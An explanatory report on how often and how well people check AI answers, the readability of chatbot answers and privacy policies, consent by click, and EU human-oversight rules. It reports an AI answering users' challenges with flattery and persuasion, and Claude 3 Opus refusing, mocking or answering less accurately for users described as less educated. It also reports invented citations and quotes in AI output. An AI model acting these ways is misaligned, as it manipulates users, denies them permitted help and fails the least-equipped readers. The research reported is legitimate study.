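In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who were better with numbers relied more on an algorithm. The researchers asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them revise their guess. They told half the participants that the estimate came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from other people.

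On average, people moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 30% of the way towards the same estimate from people. Among the roughly 100 people in the algorithm group, the more numerate moved further. The correlation was 0.21, so numeracy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how far people moved.

The person weighed 164 pounds, so those who followed the advice were right to do so. More numerate people may have been better at recognising good advice, or they may have trusted algorithms more. The experiment can't show which, because it included no bad advice. Given bad advice, more numerate people would do better than others if the first explanation is correct and worse if the second is.

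Experts did not always use advice well either. In another of their experiments, 70 American national security professionals largely ignored an algorithm's forecasts and ended up less accurate than ordinary participants.

Numeracy may not always protect people from slanted wording. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reports that the wording of health information influences people with low numeracy more. *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* reports the reverse for political risks. So a person's numeracy score better predicts whether they can redo a calculation than whether they will resist a persuasive figure.

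### Where AI still goes wrong with numbers

Early chatbots often got calculations wrong. KQED, an American public broadcaster, describes a test published in May 2024 in which ChatGPT's methods and answers to algebra and statistics problems were wrong about a third of the time. Those models produced digits the way they produced words, by predicting what was likely to come next.

Such failures are a poor guide to current systems. Leading models are much better at mathematics, and many chatbots can now write and run a short program to do the arithmetic. Errors in school mathematics have become rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) found factual errors in only 5 of 3,617 messages that Google's LearnLM drafted for pupils in the UK. Human tutors checked the drafts, so the count leaves out any errors they missed.

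The AI made more errors on harder material. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found errors in 7% of AI feedback on statistics exams. The rate was about 3% when the student's answer was correct and 11% when it was wrong, so the students who most needed good feedback were more likely to get bad feedback. In 30 cases, the AI assumed the wrong scale for a variable.

A chatbot can still make this kind of mistake when it runs code. If it divides the cut in the woman's housing benefit by her new payment instead of the old one, the program will give the wrong percentage even though the arithmetic is correct.

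*Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis* reports a trial of an older version of ChatGPT at a public health institute. The chatbot mistook the raw coefficients of a statistical model for odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. A coefficient of 0.69 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2, which means the odds double. Someone who reads 0.69 as the odds ratio will conclude that the odds fall by 31%. Redoing the calculation would not reveal the mistake, because the coefficient itself is correct.

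As AI makes fewer arithmetic errors, checking depends more on knowing which calculation is appropriate and what its result means. Professionals also use shortcuts when checking. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who work with data visualisation described how they check AI output. Eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points, and five compared summary figures such as the minimum and maximum with the source data. Only two mentioned reading the code. These shortcuts can catch a missing column or an impossible total, but they could easily miss a plausible result from the wrong formula.

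## How often users check, in surveys and usage records

Most people who use generative AI say they check its answers at least some of the time, but records of what users do after they get an answer show far fewer checks. This is partly because surveys count people while records count conversations or clicks. People probably also overstate how often they check.

### What people say about checking

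In May 2025, researchers at Google and the Ad Council, an American non-profit that makes public-service advertising, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the population by age, gender, race, region and income. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does.

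They also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check the AI's output. They received 890 usable answers, nearly as many as there were AI users in the sample.

| What people wrote | Share of the 890 answers |
|---|---|
| They check at least sometimes | 75% |
| They "always" check (part of the 75%) | 13% |
| They check rarely or not at all | 24% |
| They compare the answer with other sources | 25% |
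| They check if something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know | 11% |

The last two shares are probably too low, because people wrote down whatever came to mind, and someone who wrote only that they always check may well compare sources too. The 75% is more likely to be too high. Some people meant that they check the grammar and tone, or whether the AI understood the request, and neither check would expose a false figure. Respondents had also just answered two questions about AI mistakes, which may have made them more inclined to say that they check.

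Many people check because they have seen the AI make a mistake, such as citing a work that doesn't exist. Others check because their employer requires it or because they would be embarrassed to pass on an error. A few double-check everything, whoever wrote it.

A common reason people gave for not checking was that they use AI only for unimportant things. That may be true of them, but in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 42% of American chatbot users said they ask chatbots for medical advice. Others were saving time, including one who wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick".

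Some people stopped checking because the answers kept turning out to be right. This can be sensible if the AI is very accurate. But once they stop checking, they learn only about the errors they happen to notice, so the AI will seem more reliable to them than it is.

### Waiting for an answer to look wrong

Kelley and colleagues warn that people who check only suspicious results may miss errors that are hard to spot. The wrong percentage in the summary of the housing benefit notice is one such error. As AI systems make fewer crude mistakes, a smaller share of their errors will probably look odd enough to prompt a check.

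Many people seem to decide whether to check an answer at least partly by whether it looks wrong. *When Should I Trust This?*, a survey from October 2026, asked people whether they skip fact-checking unless the information seems obviously false. The average answer was close to neutral, but answers varied widely, so a good many people probably agreed. In addition, 38.9% said that high stakes prompt them to check. People who check for this reason can catch plausible errors, because they can know that a decision is important without knowing that the answer is wrong.

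Some heavy users may never become suspicious of AI answers. In YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, one in nine people who look up facts with AI every day say they have never seen it invent something. If 1 in 100 answers contained an invented fact, someone who asked one question a day would have a 97% chance of getting at least one such answer within a year. Unless invented facts are much rarer than that, most of these people have probably received one without noticing.

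### How the wording changes the result

Surveys that ask about regular checking find much less of it. In a survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of people said they regularly check chatbot answers, 34.6% said only sometimes, and 35.5% said rarely or never. Yet 89.5% said checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility. The marketing firm Clear Spark Digital surveyed 2,127 American adults in April 2026 and found that only 17% consistently check, according to National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*.

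Both companies stand to gain from publicity about careless AI users, and Clear Spark Digital recruited its respondents through a website that pays people to take surveys. Still, their results are fairly close to those of Kelley and colleagues. About 65% of F-Secure's respondents check at least sometimes, compared with 75% in the Google survey. In Clear Spark Digital's poll, 17% check consistently, compared with 13% in the Google survey who wrote that they always check.

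People also check some kinds of content more than others. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% work-related output. The lower share for numbers is unfortunate, because wrong figures are easy to miss. Several participants described checking as a routine they follow even when they trust the chatbot. One rechecks the chatbot's calculus and discrete mathematics, so the sample may have included a larger share of technically trained people than the general public.

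Some of the methods people use to check AI answers are weak. In Clear Spark Digital's poll, a Google search was the most popular method, but 41% of AI users said they verify an answer by asking the same AI a follow-up question, and 15% said they ask a different one. A follow-up question can expose a mistake, but the AI may also respond by defending it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged AI answers that they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the AI used flattery and other persuasion techniques.

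In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of American adults, 14% of those who write with AI said they had sent whole AI-written documents or messages without editing them. These users may have read the text and found nothing to change, but that would not explain every case.

### What people do after reading an answer

#### Clicks on sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing histories of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. The table shows what they did next.

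| Next step | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People who saw any AI summaries saw about 24 each during the month. At one click per 100 summaries, the average person would open a cited source about once every four months.

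The summaries may not have caused all the drop in ordinary clicks. Google produced them more often for long searches and questions, and someone who types a question may need only a short answer. Many of these answers also needed little checking.

Pew's method misses some checks. It records only the next page a person visited, so it can't identify someone who searched again, compared three websites and found the summary wrong. Pew also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary, and it collected the summaries in April, by which time some of them may have changed. Pew could therefore have missed a fair number of clicks, though probably not enough to make opening the sources common.

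Even people asked to judge an answer seldom open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references, so that the students could decide for themselves whether to use them. On every system, the rates at which students hovered over or clicked on references stayed below 25%. On ChatGPT, they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. They usually rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

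This is weak evidence about the public because the study was small. The students may also have known some answers already, as one question was why leaves change colour in autumn. But they had a clear instruction to judge accuracy, which most people at home don't have.

#### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks at what users wrote in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, during one week in January 2026. Anthropic used an AI model to decide whether the user did certain things at any point in each conversation. The table gives separate figures for conversations in which Claude produced something like a document, a program or an interactive tool.

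| What the user did | All conversations | Claude made a document, program or tool | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked important facts and claims | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Users checked facts in about one in 11 conversations, and less often when Claude made something that looked finished. Anthropic suggests that a polished result may make further questions seem unnecessary. But accuracy may matter less for the layout of an app than for a legal analysis, and users may test a program by running it outside the conversation.

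Users who kept refining Claude's work questioned its reasoning in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 3.2% for other users. Anthropic takes this as a reason for users to stay in the conversation and keep asking questions. However, questioning an answer requires another message, so the two behaviours would be correlated even if refining did not make people more critical.

Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges. This leaves out people who asked one question, read the answer and left, none of whom questioned the answer in the chat, so the share for all conversations would probably be lower than 8.7%. Anthropic also thinks its users in early 2026 were more comfortable with AI than the general population, which makes them a poor guide to people who rarely use it.

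### How both kinds of evidence can be right

A person who sometimes checks AI answers can still leave most of them unchecked. Someone who checks facts in 8.7% of her conversations, the average in Anthropic's data, has about an 84% chance of checking at least once in 20 conversations. She could truthfully tell a survey that she sometimes checks, even if she did so in only one or two of the 20.

Much checking also happens where the chatbot company can't see it. The woman with the benefit notice would check the summary against the paper notice or ring the benefits office, and neither would appear in a chat log or browsing history. An accountant who reruns a calculation in a spreadsheet leaves no trace in the chat, nor does someone who immediately sees that an answer contradicts what he knows. The records therefore give a minimum for how much users check, although they are fairly accurate about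 clicks.

But people who click through to a source are not always checking the answer. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford University, asked people in six countries about AI answers in search results. Of those who trust such answers, 46% said they always or often click through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. If people clicked mainly to verify, one would expect the opposite. Those who trust the answers may click because they want to read more, or they may have come to trust the answers because the sources kept agreeing with them.

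People who click through to news sources from chatbots seem to do so for verification more often than people who click through from search engines. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), those who click through from chatbots were more likely to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to say they want more detail (51%, compared with 59% of those who click through from search engines). Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often click through from one, so a little under half of chatbot news users say they regularly open the sources. People who use chatbots for news are unusually interested in news, and other chatbot users probably click less. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British study by the polling firm Ipsos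 in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links.

Self-reports about clicking look too high compared with browsing data. Across the six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often click through to the sources. If "often" means at least half the time, these people alone would produce a click rate of about 16%. Pew found 1%, or 9% counting clicks on ordinary results as well. The Reuters Institute's view that its figures are broadly in line with such tracking data therefore seems generous. Part of the gap may arise because the countries differ or because people who search a great deal click less than others, but the most likely explanation is that people remember the few searches that mattered to them or give the answer that sounds responsible.

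### Differences by age, education and habit

The best figures by age come from the 2025 Reuters Institute survey. Nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 24 said they often click through from AI search answers, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over. Younger people also trusted the answers slightly more, so their extra clicks may reflect interest more than doubt.

Much less is known about how checking varies with education and income. Kelley and colleagues asked about income but do not report checking by income, and they do not list education among their background facts. They found that age, income and similar facts explained less than 4% of the variation in how much people trust AI or expect mistakes from it. Trust was one of the main reasons people gave for not checking, so differences in checking between these groups may also be small, but this is a guess. Clear Spark Digital recorded education,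 so it could compare graduates with other people.

Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on habit than on circumstances. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found, in an experiment where people could check the answers, that the strongest influence was each person's own tendency to check or not, whatever the situation. How much participants knew about chatbots did not predict whether they checked, but those who knew more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge may therefore help people judge what they find without making them more likely to check.

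Reading and number skills could work in a similar way, though the experiment did not show this. If they do, good readers who don't habitually check would miss the same errors as weak readers, and weak readers would still fail at the harder checks even if they checked everything.

### A rough estimate of how many answers people check correctly

AI users are expected to succeed at a Level 3 reading task about 50% of the time. If reading skill is unrelated to how often users check answers, about half of all attempts to check an answer would succeed. The table applies this rate to three of the figures above.

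| Assumption | Share of answers people try to check | Share they check correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who says they check at least sometimes checks every answer (Kelley and colleagues) | 75% | 38% |
| Those who say they regularly check do so every time, and others never do (F-Secure) | 30% | 15% |
| People check only when the chat shows it (Anthropic) | 8.7% | 4% |

The 38% figure is far too high because most of these people check only some answers. The 4% figure leaves out every check made outside the chat, so it is probably too low. The 15% figure rests on a crude assumption, but a more realistic one gives nearly the same result. If regular checkers try to check 70% of answers and occasional checkers 20%, people try to check 28% of all answers and succeed with 14%. Since people tend to overstate their checking, the true share is probably between 4% and 15%.

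The estimate would be higher if good readers check more often than weak readers, and higher for important answers, which people say they check more. It would be lower for answers with no source at hand.

### Professionals who did not check

High literacy does not protect people who don't check AI outputs. In 2023 a New York lawyer submitted a court filing that cited fake cases from ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and the reply was yes. 41% of AI users described the same kind of check to Clear Spark Digital.

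The consulting firm Deloitte used an AI model for part of a report to the Australian government, and in 2025 it agreed to repay part of its fee. An academic had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Knowing about AI did not help much either. According to Axios, the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI lost his job because his published story about a misbehaving AI agent included quotations that an AI had made up.

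All of these errors would have been easy to check. A lawyer can find out whether a case exists with one search in a legal database, and a reporter can compare a quotation with the interview. Both tasks require far less reading skill than deciding which claims in a long summary the source supports. These people almost certainly had the skill, so they must have skipped the check or done it carelessly.

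One likely reason users don't check is that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. Axios also cites research from March 2026 on service workers who fail to validate AI-generated content. The main reason was that nobody was paying attention to the errors, which would give workers little reason to look for them.

Such cases can't show how often professionals fail to check, because nobody knows how many documents they have drafted with AI. A hundred court filings with invented citations would be alarming if lawyers had drafted only a thousand with AI, but much less so if they had drafted a million. The known cases also include only errors that someone caught and made public. Court filings are especially likely to produce them because the opposing lawyers have a good reason to look up every citation, while an invented figure in an internal memo may never come to light. Successful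 checks are missing too, since a lawyer who finds a false citation before filing doesn't make the news.

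## Readability of AI answers and informed consent

People have to be able to read an AI answer before they can check it. Researchers often judge how hard a text is with a readability formula, which estimates the school grade a reader needs. This takes little effort because no readers have to take part, but it measures only the text, not whether anyone understands it.

### How a reading grade is calculated

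One of the most common formulas, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, uses only the length of the sentences and words:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose the housing benefit notice reads: "Recipients must notify the authority of any change in employment within fourteen days and provide documentary evidence of earnings." This is one sentence of 19 words and 40 syllables, so its grade is 7.4 + 24.8 − 15.6, or about 16.7. Grade 16 is the last year of an American bachelor's degree. A plainer version is: "You must report your new job within fourteen days. You must also send us a payslip." This version has two sentences, 16 words and 21 syllables, so its grade is 3.0.

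Changing the "and" in the first version to "or", as in the chatbot's faulty summary, does not change the grade. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* notes that these formulas do not measure comprehension or accuracy.

Other formulas use measures such as letters per word or the share of long words, and they can give quite different grades. In one audit, ChatGPT's answers about a wrist injury scored at grade 8.1 on Flesch-Kincaid and 11.4 on another formula. Grades are therefore most useful for comparing texts scored with the same formula.

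Readability grades also don't convert into literacy survey levels, because a grade describes only a text, while a level describes what a person can do with one. Finding a deadline in a plain one-page letter may be a Level 1 task, but deciding whether the same letter supports a claim could be Level 3. A high grade does suggest that a text will tire weak readers.

### The reading level of health answers

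The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health commonly recommend a sixth-grade level for patient materials, according to *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*. Chatbots usually miss this target in English. The table gives typical Flesch-Kincaid grades from three audits:

| Subject of the questions | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
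|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrist injury | 8.1 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| Anaesthesia for children | 8.7 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Liver damage from cancer immunotherapy | 15.9 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 16.8 |

The wrist figures come from *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The anaesthesia figures come from *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*. Most of the liver questions in *Evaluation of large language models for ICI-related liver injury* were ones a specialist would ask, so the answers are weak evidence of what patients receive.

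A sixth-grade reading level is hard to reach in medical writing, since a single unavoidable word such as "hyperaldosteronism" raises the grade of a whole sentence. American patient leaflets also miss that target, averaging a 9th- to 12th-grade level according to Miedema, Kado and colleagues, so the chatbots' answers for patients are about as hard to read as the leaflets they might replace.

Good organisation can make up for some of the difficulty. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, answers about back pain averaged grade 11.5 on the SMOG readability formula, yet scored 86 out of 100 on a checklist for understandability. They used explicit wording and dealt with one topic at a time. AI answers can also sometimes meet the target. *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education* found median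 grades between 5.5 and 7 for answers about a chest deformity, using a scale for Chinese text whose grades may not match American ones.

An adult at Level 1 could probably pick out one clear instruction from an answer written at a grade 8 reading level, but might not follow it if it depended on several conditions. An adult at Level 2 could probably follow most of the answer but would have more trouble comparing it with a medical website.

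In the wrist audit, 8 of the 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini, whose answers were also the hardest to read. With only 11 answers per chatbot, this overlap may be due to chance, but it is bad for weak readers.

### Whether less educated users get worse answers

Some models have given less accurate answers to users who seemed to have little education. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) put a short biography of the supposed user before multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small model Llama 3-8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

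In one of their experiments, they wrote pairs of biographies that differed in education but had the same hobbies and other details. These are the shares of science questions that the models got right:

| Model | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
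| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude shows the clearest effect of education, especially for the Iranian user. GPT-4 hardly changed in this experiment, although it lost two to three points with another set of low-education biographies. Llama did worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so these biographies may have confused it.

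Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users about 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a biography. GPT-4 wrote several of the biographies, some in response to a request for someone "very uneducated", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the results. But the set-up is less artificial now that chatbots store personal details from earlier conversations.

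The three models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on today's leading models. Related tests give mixed results. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found very little bias in GPT-5.2's advice about students, but Grok's advice varied markedly with the student's social class. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found small differences by user status overall, though in some subject areas an AI judge rated the answers to high-status users as more helpful. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found that four models gave simpler explanations to students with low incomes. Simpler explanations may help weak readers, but income is a poor way to identify them.

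How a question is written also affects the quality of the answer. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models with downloadable weights English versions of writing requests that varied in fluency. A one-point improvement on one aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The effect of fluency is uncertain because one AI model wrote the prompts and another, which agreed only moderately with human raters, judged the answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, found that typing errors and second-language English together generally lowered model performance more than either did alone.

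The best current models may well treat less educated users more equally than Claude 3 Opus did, but clumsy writing probably still puts users at some disadvantage, at least with the open models.

Even a large gap in accuracy between users would matter less than the gap in their reading skill. Claude 3 Opus was wrong on 5.9% of the science questions for the educated American and 8.3% for the less educated one. Suppose the first reads at Level 4 and the second at Level 1, and both compare every answer with a source, which is a Level 3 task. At the success rates in the OECD's test, the Level 4 reader would miss 15% of the errors and accept about 1 wrong answer per 100 questions, while the Level 1 reader would miss 81% and accept nearly 7. If Claude's error rate had been 5.9% for both, the Level 1 reader would still accept almost 5.

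### Privacy policies and consent forms

The documents people must accept before using a chatbot are harder to read than most of its answers. Tao, Pan and colleagues collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). The median Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025. The policies averaged 3,346 words, or about 14 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute.

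Tao and colleagues also call the policies highly vague, because 75% of sentences contain at least one word such as "might" or "sometimes". This measure is crude, since "might" is sometimes the accurate word, and general software policies had nearly the same share (72%) in 2021. Length is a bigger problem, especially as many policies link to further documents. The AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* counted the documents that make up each service's terms and found a range from one for Mistral's Le Chat to seven for ChatGPT.

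Careful reading may not help when a privacy policy contradicts itself. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, cites an analysis that found contradictions in 14.2% of 11,430 app policies.

Medical consent forms are easier to read than AI privacy policies but still well above a sixth-grade level. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports that forms for clinical research are long, legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, and that many participants understand the research poorly. People can do much better with a standard explanation. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, participants scored 6.8 out of 8 on questions about a consent scenario, though the test had no validated pass mark.

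### Whether a click counts as consent

In medical ethics, valid consent usually requires someone to disclose the relevant facts and the patient to understand them, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to make the decision. People who read poorly can still have that capacity. A man who can't get through a consent form may weigh up an operation well once a nurse has explained it.

The argument against consent by click is that a privacy policy discloses the facts but doesn't inform people who can't follow it. A policy of 3,346 words is almost certainly beyond most of the 26% of adults at or below Level 1 in literacy, and many of the 31% at Level 2 would struggle too. If finding out how a company uses a person's chats is a typical Level 3 task, about 47% of adults would succeed. The others have not given informed consent when they click "I agree", even if they tried to read the policy.

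One problem with this argument is that good readers rarely read these policies either, so their consent is no better informed. Poor literacy is therefore not the main reason consent by click fails. But when companies defend the practice by pointing out that users were free to read the policy, the defence doesn't work for a large minority, because reading it would not have helped them much.

Nearly everyone can read the notice "AI can make mistakes", which has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 3.7. But a person who accepts a risk also needs some idea of how large it is and how to guard against it, and the notice gives neither. A user at Level 1 may fully understand the sentence and still be unable to find the mistake, so it would be unfair to treat the notice as that user's agreement to accept the consequences of any error.

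#### Key facts, spoken explanations and defaults

Defenders of consent can reply that nobody needs to understand a whole policy. Patients agree to anaesthesia without knowing the pharmacology, and a chatbot user may need only a few facts, such as whether the company trains its models on their chats and how to stop it. A company could explain these in three short sentences. Stanford University (2025) reports that six leading American companies use customers' conversations for training and that only some let them opt out.

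This would help with understanding but not with fairness. A document can be short and simple and still give a platform sweeping one-sided powers, as the Applied Social Media Lab's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) points out. The company would also choose which facts are "key".

Consent can also be spoken. A nurse can explain a study, ask the patient to repeat the main points in their own words, and correct any misunderstanding. This removes most of the reading, but risk figures are still difficult to understand. The staff time required is practical for an operation but not for hundreds of millions of chatbot accounts. A recorded explanation would be cheaper, but nobody would be there to notice if the listener was confused.

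Default protections look more promising for chatbots. If companies could not train on chats unless the user opted in, someone who read nothing would keep their conversations out of training. Most people probably stay with the default. In a survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, only 7% had opted out of training. Some of the others may not have minded, but many misunderstood how opting out works. With an opt-in default, companies would lose data that some users would gladly have given. Defaults also can't replace consent where the right choice depends on the person, as with surgery.

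### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to explain what they do with personal data in an intelligible form, using clear and plain language. A written request for consent must meet the same standard. The law sets no reading grade, but the EU's data protection authorities interpret "intelligible" to mean that an average member of the intended audience should understand the text.

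The average adult reads at Level 2, so a policy for the general public written at a grade 15.7 reading level probably fails this test. The test is also lenient, because a large share of below-average readers will not understand a text that the average reader only just understands.

The GDPR also allows companies to use data without consent on other grounds, such as a contract or a "legitimate interest". Plain language still matters in these cases, because people can't object to a use of their data that they don't know about. Tao and colleagues report that Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to inform people properly about how ChatGPT used their data. OpenAI said it would appeal.

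Research ethics rules more closely resemble the replies above. US rules for federally funded research require language the participant can understand, and consent forms must generally begin with a short presentation of the key information. Researchers may also explain a study orally in front of a witness and have the participant sign a short form. Emanuel and colleagues based one of the forms they tested on a summary template the US Food and Drug Administration drafted in 2024.

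#### AI note-taking in medical care

Some doctors now use AI tools that record a consultation and draft the medical note. To consent, the patient needs to know that the tool records the conversation, who keeps the recording, that the doctor will check the note, and that refusing won't affect their care. A doctor can say this in under a minute, so a patient at Level 1 can understand it as well as anyone.

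Voluntary consent is harder to secure, because a patient who is ill and wants help may not feel free to refuse. Consent to the recording also doesn't make the note accurate, so it should not count as a safeguard against mistakes. If the draft lists the wrong dose and the doctor misses it, the patient could catch the error only by reading a note written for other doctors.

### Rewriting texts in plainer language

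AI can also make difficult texts easier. In the largest trial, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues used Google's Gemini to simplify 31 passages on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to see the original, the simplified version or both, and asked them two multiple-choice questions about each passage.

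People who read the original text answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for those who read the simplified text. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles but only 3.5 for legal texts, which are the closest to terms of service. The overall gain was similar when people could no longer look at the text while answering.

An average gain of four points is modest, and people still got more than half of the questions wrong. The researchers are from Google. They used a model that is now old, so newer models might do better. The trial also left out people who did not use English as a main language, some of whom might have gained more. Other research suggests that simplifying text also helps weaker readers. *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification* (2025), which repeated an earlier study, found that simplified content improved people's answers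 whatever their education or level of English. Oddly, more educated people did slightly worse in the repeat but better in the original, so the results call for some caution.

Guidroz and colleagues found that simplified texts also made people more confident in their answers. This is welcome if the simplified text is accurate, but if it contains an error, such as an "and" changed to an "or", readers will be more confident about something false.

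To limit such errors, the researchers had another Gemini model split the original into single claims, look for each one in the rewrite, and penalize claims that were missing, distorted or invented. They used this method on texts averaging only 62 words to improve the rewriting model's instructions. A consent form contains many more claims that a rewrite could lose, and a checking model may overlook some of the same things as the model that wrote the text.

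Asking readers whether a simplified text seems accurate is a poor way to check that it is. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that simplified information about diabetes was easier to read and that people still perceived it as accurate. But readers can't tell from the simplified text alone that an exception has been left out, and those who needed the rewrite are the least able to find the exception in the original.

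If a hospital uses AI to simplify its consent form, a doctor and a lawyer can check the simplified version against the original once, and every later patient gets the corrected text. A patient who pastes the original form into a chatbot at home gets a new rewrite that nobody has checked.

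## People assigned to oversee AI decisions

The woman with the housing benefit notice checks a chatbot's summary herself. At the benefits office, a caseworker may have to check an AI system's recommendation on her claim. This is human oversight, in which a named person must review the system's output and can override it. The caseworker has powers the woman lacks, but he too has to read two texts and notice where they differ.

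### What the law requires of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those that rank job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, reverse that output in any particular case and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness is a weak safeguard, because people who know about this bias can still be subject to it.

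The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses an AI system to choose reviewers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not explain how much competence is necessary or set a minimum for reading or number skills.

The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

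Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then usually demand that a human intervene. An employer can't avoid the rule by having someone approve every recommendation unread. The EU's data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

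### The 2026 changes to the AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, lists the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, lending and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
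| AI in products that have their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market before the new date only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged recruitment system indefinitely without complying.

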